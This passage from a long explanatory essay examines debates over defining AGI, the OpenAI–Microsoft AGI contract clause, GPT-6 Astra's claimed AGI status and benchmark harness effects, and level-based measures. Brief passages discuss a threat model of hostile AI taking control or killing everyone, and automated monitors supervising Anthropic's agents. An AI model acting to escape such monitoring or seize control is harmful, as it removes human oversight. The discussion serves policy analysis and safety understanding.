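Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of catastrophe by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks people give it, and power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access people grant it. They say Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes the two, since it includes both proving theorems and ordering materials or directing experiments. People can let an AI prove theorems without letting it order materials or direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect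 businesses to have strong commercial reasons to supervise AI, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it shows only that people could withhold power from a capable system. The claim that they will is a prediction about how companies and governments will act under competitive pressure, and someone can accept the distinction and still predict that they won't.

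If all these premises hold, a declaration of AGI should change nothing for businesses, governments or safety researchers. The one exception in 2025 was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which attached legal rights to AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor advised businesses to test AI carefully before adopting it, and governments to help AI, including existing systems, spread safely.

The writer Jasmine Sun took a similar view in *agi (disambiguation)* (2025), predicting that some company would declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the outside world would look much the same as the day before. She compared AGI to climate "tipping points", arguing that people who focus on one threshold swing between complacency and doom while the damage from wildfires and species loss builds up unevenly.

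### Vagueness that grows with proximity

Claims that AGI had arrived continued after o3. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that human-level machine intelligence already existed by any reasonable standard. They defined general intelligence by its breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality, according to *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026). Other experts still thought AGI was a decade or more away.

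Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained this disagreement in 2026 by calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. The differences between these concepts did not matter when AGI was far away. In the early 2000s, when every real system was narrow, everyone understood which direction "AGI" pointed in. People could also imagine AI progressing smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, and meeting all the definitions at about the same time.

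Because AI abilities are uneven across tasks, Toner thinks that current systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. One person may use "AGI" to mean o3 with its tools, and another to mean AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner would have retired the term in 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI was not.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving across the country to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. At the start, the driver doesn't need to know exactly where the region begins. Near the end, passengers can reasonably disagree about whether they have arrived, even though the Bay Area is a real place and they were right about where they were going.

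Disagreement about when AGI arrives would grow even if forecasters kept the same definitions and dates. Suppose that AI meets the loosest definition of AGI in 2025 and the strictest in 2040. In 2000, two forecasters who knew these dates but used different definitions would have said that AGI was 25 and 40 years away, both far off. In 2026, one would say that it arrived last year and the other that it was 14 years away. The gap between the dates is still 15 years, but it matters much more now because the forecasters disagree about whether AGI already exists.

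This account is less critical of the concept of AGI than Narayanan and Kapoor's. They see the number of definitions as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that no threshold in a system's abilities brings sudden effects. Irving's comparison implies that definitions would multiply even if some part of the region contained an important threshold, so growing disagreement is poor evidence for or against sudden effects.

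### Thresholds that might matter

Toner wants to replace AGI with more specific milestones, depending on what change people expect. One is fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Another is AI as adaptable as people, which could cause permanent job losses because displaced workers would have no new tasks to move to. A third is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which people should treat differently. For anyone who only wants to say that AI has far to go, she suggests "superintelligence", a term that is also vague but describes something still far off.

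Fully automated AI research has the clearest claim to be a real threshold. Suppose AI does some share of the work 100 times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed:

| Share of research work done by AI | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 1x |
| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 9x |
| 99% | 50x |
| 100% | 100x |

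Automating the last tenth of the work adds far more speed than automating the first nine tenths. Narayanan and Kapoor can use this result to argue that a small remainder of human work, or of slow experiments, will limit the overall speed. Forecasters who expect an explosion can reply that removing the remainder would then greatly increase it. Even then, the speed would rise continuously, though steeply, as the automated share of the work approached 100%.

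The argument that diffusion is slow is also weaker for AI research than for other work, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to change. Ajeya Cotra expects companies in the AI supply chain to automate themselves eagerly, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical constraints would delay them by more than about two years once the technology is ready.

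Cotra's own proposal is the self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

The milestone is tied to the danger of a hostile AI killing everyone, since an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply. But AI might take control of the world earlier, while still relying on people for physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for this milestone before taking precautions. Her definition depends on how widely companies deploy AI and robots as well as on what AI can do. She considers this an advantage, though a slow roll-out of robots could delay the milestone even if the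 AI was ready. She expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

People will also disagree about when these substitutes have been reached, particularly for a milestone such as "AI could take over from humanity". A more precise milestone would be AI that can do 99% of today's remote jobs. But forecasters would then have to estimate how hard the last few jobs are to automate, including some that people may keep for legal reasons, and how the resulting date relates to the danger they care about. The vaguer milestone may be more useful to someone who has to finish safety research by a deadline. They need to estimate when that deadline is, and a steadily rising graph doesn't provide a date.

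### AGI as a way to raise money

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI is a misleading name for real progress. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender doubt that the name refers to any particular technology. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls it a vague term that attracts billions in investment and public money while helping technology executives avoid accountability. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit whoever offers them.

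They are also concerned about the effects on policy, and write that promises of AGI helped to justify the Stargate data-centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that people should worry less about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. In each case, the prospect of AGI was used as a reason to put off dealing with a present problem.

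Some later critics go further. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) argues that terms such as "super intelligence" misdirect public concern and derail policy, and cites President Trump's proposal to use that term for frontier AI. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education-technology writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's label, "normal technology".

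Hanna and Bender explain why companies might announce AGI too early, and their argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from a definition. It is not evidence about how fast AI is improving, because a term can help companies raise money while the technology advances quickly. They also described chatbots as programs that are good at one thing, predicting words. That description was already contested in 2025 and is hard to reconcile with models that now write most of the software at some companies and solve research-level mathematics problems.

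### Diffusion after a year of fast adoption

Software engineering is a good test of the diffusion premise, because AI is especially capable there and few regulations slow its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe the profession's adoption of AI as exceptionally rapid, which is evidence against the idea that adoption always takes decades. AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly enough for the AI Futures Project to use it as one way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. But revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and a firm can pay for AI long before it has reorganised its work.

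AI's effects have been much smaller than its adoption would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They explain the difference by describing software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which AI has compressed the middle layer, where the code is written, but people still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

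Amdahl's law gives a rough check on this explanation. If an eightfold speed-up in one part of the job makes the whole job 1.3 times as fast, that part must originally have taken about 26% of the time. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so the figure is plausible. Even instant coding would then make the whole job only about 1.36 times as fast. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, but the numbers fit the claim that writing code is no longer the main constraint.

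The limit holds only as long as AI does not change the other layers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as AI takes over some decisions, people move to higher-level ones, and that society can insist on human accountability. The release figures cannot show whether this will continue, because they come from a period when people still made most of the decisions.

Employment data also suggest a gradual change. Narayanan and Kapoor cite economists at the Federal Reserve who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After five years, that would leave roughly 14% fewer engineers than there would have been without AI. New York asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000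 workers. Slower hiring is a more important sign than layoffs because, as the essay notes, AI affects jobs mainly through hiring.

### AI's share of AI research

The premise that innovation will continue at human speed is more doubtful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. The index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

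The method leaves room for doubt because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to measure Claude's importance. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Still, grading errors would need to have changed a lot in six months to explain a rise from below 1% to 26%.

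Narayanan responded in September 2026 that the chart did not mean an intelligence explosion was near. He wrote that delegating tasks to AI is different from automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as making progress faster. He expects people to remain responsible for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. He cited software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but that milestone did not produce the explosion in output that some people had expected.

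There is now some evidence that AI is also speeding up progress. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is uncertain, but it suggests that automating tasks and accelerating research are not strictly separate. Even so, doubling the pace of progress is far from making it explosive.

Experiments with open-ended research support Narayanan's caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When they found problems in reviewing their own work, they added caveats instead of changing direction. Earlier that year, in *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*,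 Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported that three of their four attempts at autonomous research failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The researchers also acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting an intelligence explosion. The agents predate GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date. Still, it suggests that AI can automate a high share of tasks and have poor judgement about which research to pursue.

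Anthropic's figures also bear on the distinction between capability and power. IT之家 reports that the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer. People did choose how much access to give these agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor say they can. But at this scale AI does most of the supervision, so keeping humans in control depends on how reliable the monitors are as well as on how much access people give the agents.

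The claim that nobody will know when AGI arrives has held up best. Seventeen months after o3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a briefing quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

### Narayanan and Kapoor's later position

Narayanan and Kapoor have not withdrawn the essay, and a September 2026 list of their work still includes it among the foundational pieces. They have also refused to treat disappointing products as support for its argument. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that one release should not change anyone's view of where AI is going.

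They now give more attention to recursive self-improvement. In the 2025 essay, they already accepted that it might be possible and might have sudden effects, but argued that definitions of AGI don't capture it, because AI could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, presented at a conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from recursive self-improvement. He still argued that nothing companies achieve in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

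In his September note, he wrote that human control could break down at "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop that doesn't need people. He considers it a better target for regulation than superintelligence or limits on computing power. He thinks this threshold in what AI does calls for action, although he and Kapoor had denied that AGI does.

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they were founding a research organisation, STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society. But one of STABL's four research directions is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement by repeatedly giving new models long, open-ended research tasks like the two that agents failed in August.

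## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract and the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

From July 2019 to April 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied valuable rights, and eventually payments, to the arrival of AGI. The companies ended that link about four months before OpenAI's president said he personally believed AGI had arrived.

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that licensing would fund the work on AGI, which the deal would not cover.

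*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (techyes, 2026) reports that the 36-page contract of 2019 repeats the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter almost word for word, requiring AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had made the text public. The 2019 announcement described a system that masters more fields than any one person could, each to the level of a world expert. AI could outperform people at most paid work without meeting that description.

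OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. In 2023, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but according to court documents that GeekWire reviewed, it could veto changes to OpenAI's structure because it had supplied 85% of the investors' money.

For OpenAI, the clause protected its mission by ensuring that no investor would own rights to the technology that was supposed to benefit everyone. It was also a potential way out of the partnership. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, but Microsoft was so far behind in AI that it agreed anyway. Anyone who doubted that AGI was coming would also have seen the clause as a small concession, because they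 would have expected a licence to everything short of AGI to cover everything. Two companies with opposite expectations about AGI could therefore both think they had a good deal.

### The $100 billion profit test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' 2023 agreement had a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total (report quoted in Simon Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

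Profits are easier to check than whether AI outperforms people at most work, but they have little to do with intelligence, since a narrow system could pass the test by selling extremely well and a brilliant one would fail if OpenAI gave it away. The word "able" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI might have relied on forecast profits instead of money already earned.

The test makes more sense as protection for investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that in early 2023 Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money. The test's $100 billion also covered other early investors, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are close enough to suggest that Microsoft would have lost its rights only after its investment had paid off.

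OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. Even if it had earned $20 billion a year from 2029 on, its total profits would not have reached $100 billion until the end of 2033.

Reports differ on whether the profit test replaced the charter's definition. According to The Information, OpenAI could not reach AGI without passing the test. Futurism's summary calls the profit milestone "sufficient AGI" and presents it as a second declaration OpenAI could make. OpenAI executives had reportedly also discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so that declaration would have required a very loose reading of "most economically valuable work".

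By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about AGI in ways that suited their interests. According to a report excerpted by OODA Loop, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a milestone was possible. The Decoder quotes Nadella calling it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone, and Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term".

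### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In autumn 2025, each company needed something from the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. GeekWire's documents show that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to do this. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. According to Fortune (2025), that decision had been OpenAI's alone.

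OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Six months later they signed another agreement, which removed the need for a declaration. The table compares the terms that Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026) announced.

| Term | Agreement of 28 October 2025 | Agreement of 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
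| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer time | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

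Under the October agreement, a declaration of AGI could no longer cut Microsoft off from new models, but it still affected OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, so the share would have been about $4 billion a year.

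Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring. If verification had let OpenAI keep a dollar it would otherwise have paid Microsoft, Microsoft would have lost the dollar but gained about 27 cents through its stake. Microsoft therefore still had a reason to want verification late, while OpenAI had a reason to want it early. Microsoft also had a smaller reason to want OpenAI to declare AGI early. It could now develop AGI itself, but until OpenAI declared AGI, any models Microsoft built for this purpose with OpenAI's technology had to stay below a limit on computing power.

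A panel takes the decision away from the people who stand to gain from it, but its members still need a definition of AGI. When the agreement came out, Transformer wrote that it was unclear what definition the panel would use or how the panel would work. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the "AGI definition and processes are unchanged", without describing either.

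Two months later, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. There was also pressure to settle because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute a related deal between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business. That same month, OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

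Whether the new payment terms helped OpenAI or Microsoft depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. Under the old agreement, verification at the end of 2027 would have stopped the revenue share three years earlier than the new agreement does, but OpenAI would have kept paying for longer if the panel had not verified AGI by the end of 2030. If OpenAI was confident of early verification, it should therefore have preferred the old payment terms. It may not have been confident, or it may have cared more about the cap and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies.

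### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In a press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In an interview, he said he personally thought "we're there".

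Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Huang mentioned the amount of Nvidia hardware used to train Astra before that sentence, and the 400,000 further Nvidia chips about to go into service after it.

Neither man gave a definition or a test, so the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. It found no generally accepted test. The candidates include Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test (a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and the Employment Test (AI must do the jobs that people do for pay). The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight of them as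 strong evidence of generality.

Researchers had never tried Astra on many of these tests. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Using that evidence assumes that a newer model keeps every ability of the older ones. This assumption is plausible for conversation but would still need checking, as it would for the Metaculus question that requires one system to meet four conditions.

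The results OpenAI did publish were uneven. Astra got a near-perfect score on FrontierMath, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks done by typing commands. With tools, it got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. None of these percentages can be converted into a share of economically valuable work. The usefulness of a model that fails a quarter of computer tasks might depend largely on how easily someone can catch the failures.

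Within days of the claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased, more capable model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society cautions against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. The proof is better evidence of OpenAI's ability to build capable models than of Astra's own abilities.

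### Two scores on the same games

Brockman drew attention to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. With it, Astra could keep only its written notes between moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long.

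The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Across all six settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Astra could therefore work out nearly all the games, even with little reasoning, as long as it kept track of its earlier reasoning, so the standard score partly measures how well it writes notes to itself.

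The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

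The adapter allows a fairer comparison between AI and people, because the roughly 500 members of the public who set the human baseline kept their reasoning between moves, though they had no scratch pad. The Huxiu commentary goes further and argues for measuring the whole system of model, memory and tools, since people also rely on writing, instruments and colleagues. ARC Prize nevertheless expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra still missed more than a third of the available score with that harness.

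With the adapter, Astra needed on average 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because an AI might solve a game only after much more trial and error. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excluded those who got stuck.

Even so, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

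Astra soon lost its lead. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra's score had been enough to make it AGI, three companies would have had AGI by mid-November.

### Arguments for and against the claim

Brockman's main argument was that Astra can operate a computer. It fills in forms, works through spreadsheets and moves around websites, often faster than any person. This is a reasonable argument for generality, because so much office work is done on computers that a model able to use one isn't limited to one kind of job. It is weaker evidence that the model does most of those jobs better than people, as OpenAI's charter requires for AGI.

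Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google also thinks that AGI exists, but he dates it to the first large language models. He told Musser that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model that learns to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. If they are right, AGI exists, as Brockman said, but he was wrong about when it was created.

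The critics used different standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but they wouldn't show that it falls short of the charter's weaker condition, since AI could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something a child finds easy.

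Ben Goertzel, who helped introduce the term AGI, tried Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster. He thought it lacked a creative spark. But doing the same work much faster is one way to outperform people economically, so his experience counts against the claim that Astra is AGI only if AGI has to be creative.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. Astra partly answers this objection by learning each ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer actions than people needed, but the test doesn't count the enormous amount of text and computing used to train it.

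Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney criticised the charter's definition. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why economic value should define intelligence. She does not believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. This is a strong objection to Huang's announcement, but it applies equally to a confident denial, so she can conclude only that nobody has shown Astra to be AGI.

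### What depended on the word

The contract made some rights depend on whether AGI had been reached, and both companies eventually found this unworkable. In 2019, when AGI seemed distant, they could leave the definition loose. As models improved, this became a commercial risk, because a plausible declaration of AGI might have ended rights worth billions. The reported profit test made the condition easier to measure by moving it away from what most people mean by AGI. The expert panel changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Fixed dates let the companies settle how long Microsoft would receive money and technology without agreeing on what AGI is.

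The original contract also excluded AGI, the technology that OpenAI thought most important to keep for everyone's benefit, from Microsoft's commercial rights. OpenAI gave up that protection in October 2025, when Microsoft's licence began to cover models made after AGI, and gave up the trigger for payments later.

If the October agreement had still applied in September 2026, OpenAI could have turned Brockman's opinion into a formal declaration. The panel would then have had to decide whether Astra was AGI using evidence much like the AGI Society's, which lacked results for many tests that nobody had run. At 2025 revenue, about $4 billion a year would have depended on the panel's decision.

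Under the April agreement, his remarks changed no payment or licence between the two companies. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that declaring AGI gives nobody a reason to act, although the contract had shown that two parties can create such a reason. OpenAI sells access to Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that run it, so both could benefit from the excitement, and neither would owe anyone anything if the claim turned out to be wrong. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

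## AGI as a level or a percentage

Brockman and his critics argued about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Other researchers instead measure how close a model is to AGI, in levels or as a percentage. People who disagree about when to use the word "AGI" could then still agree on how far a model has progressed.

### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out the best-known levels, which are modeled on the numbered levels of self-driving cars. It grades AI by performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and by generality (the range of tasks it can do).

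| Level | Performance required | Narrow AI at this level | General AI at this level in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
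| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but they were at Level 1 overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

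The levels help explain some disagreements about AGI. Morris and colleagues match Level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI already exists, and place OpenAI's charter definition nearer Level 4. People using these two standards could therefore disagree about whether a model is AGI and both be right. Most other definitions fit Level 2, which Morris and colleagues thought might bring rapid social change.

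Morris and colleagues did not propose a test for their levels of AGI, so nobody could use them to decide which level a real system had reached. They did not specify which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high but below 100%.

The share of tasks required matters a lot when a model's abilities are uneven. Suppose a model must reach a level on 90 of 100 tasks to be rated at that level. A model at the 99th percentile on 89 tasks and the 40th on the other 11 would be only Emerging. A model exactly at the median on 90 tasks and very poor at the other 10 would be Competent, although most employers would prefer the first. Five levels create five thresholds, each with the same problem as a single AGI threshold.

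*Levels of AGI* has only two grades of generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also wanted finer grades. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaced these two with five, based on how many kinds of task a system masters.

Another response is to make the levels more exact. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for each level. For instance, a system must keep improving in at least one domain for seven days in a row to count as "Self-Improving AI". Anyone with the data can check whether a system meets this condition, but a system that improves for seven days is hardly different from one that improves for six.

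### DeepMind's cognitive profile

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for the missing test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties that they think a highly capable and general system needs. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
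- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Problem solving and social cognition, the other two, combine several of the basic ones.

Developers would test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't be in the training data, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for a faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

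In 2023, *Levels of AGI* compared AI with people skilled at each task. Burnell and colleagues instead want a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Few adults know much law, so a model could outscore the median adult on a test of legal knowledge and still score below the median lawyer. Outperforming half of the comparison group is therefore easier in the newer framework, at least for specialist skills.

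Burnell and colleagues report the ten scores as a profile and do not add them up. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and a total could hide that weakness.

A profile can still be used to define a milestone, such as the point at which a system beats the median person on all ten faculties. Few people would pass that test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties and scores that follow a bell curve, only one person in eleven would pass.

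The profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some faculties, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them.

They prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't reveal how the parts work. But a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. A system that can search the web might also do well on a test of memory for historical facts without remembering any.

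### The ten-domain score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores real models on a different list of ten abilities. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the critic Gary Marcus.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major intelligence tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

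| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
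| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain contains narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, finding the rule behind a pattern is worth 4 points, while logical deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each. Retrieval includes 4 points for not making up facts, and neither model earned any of them.

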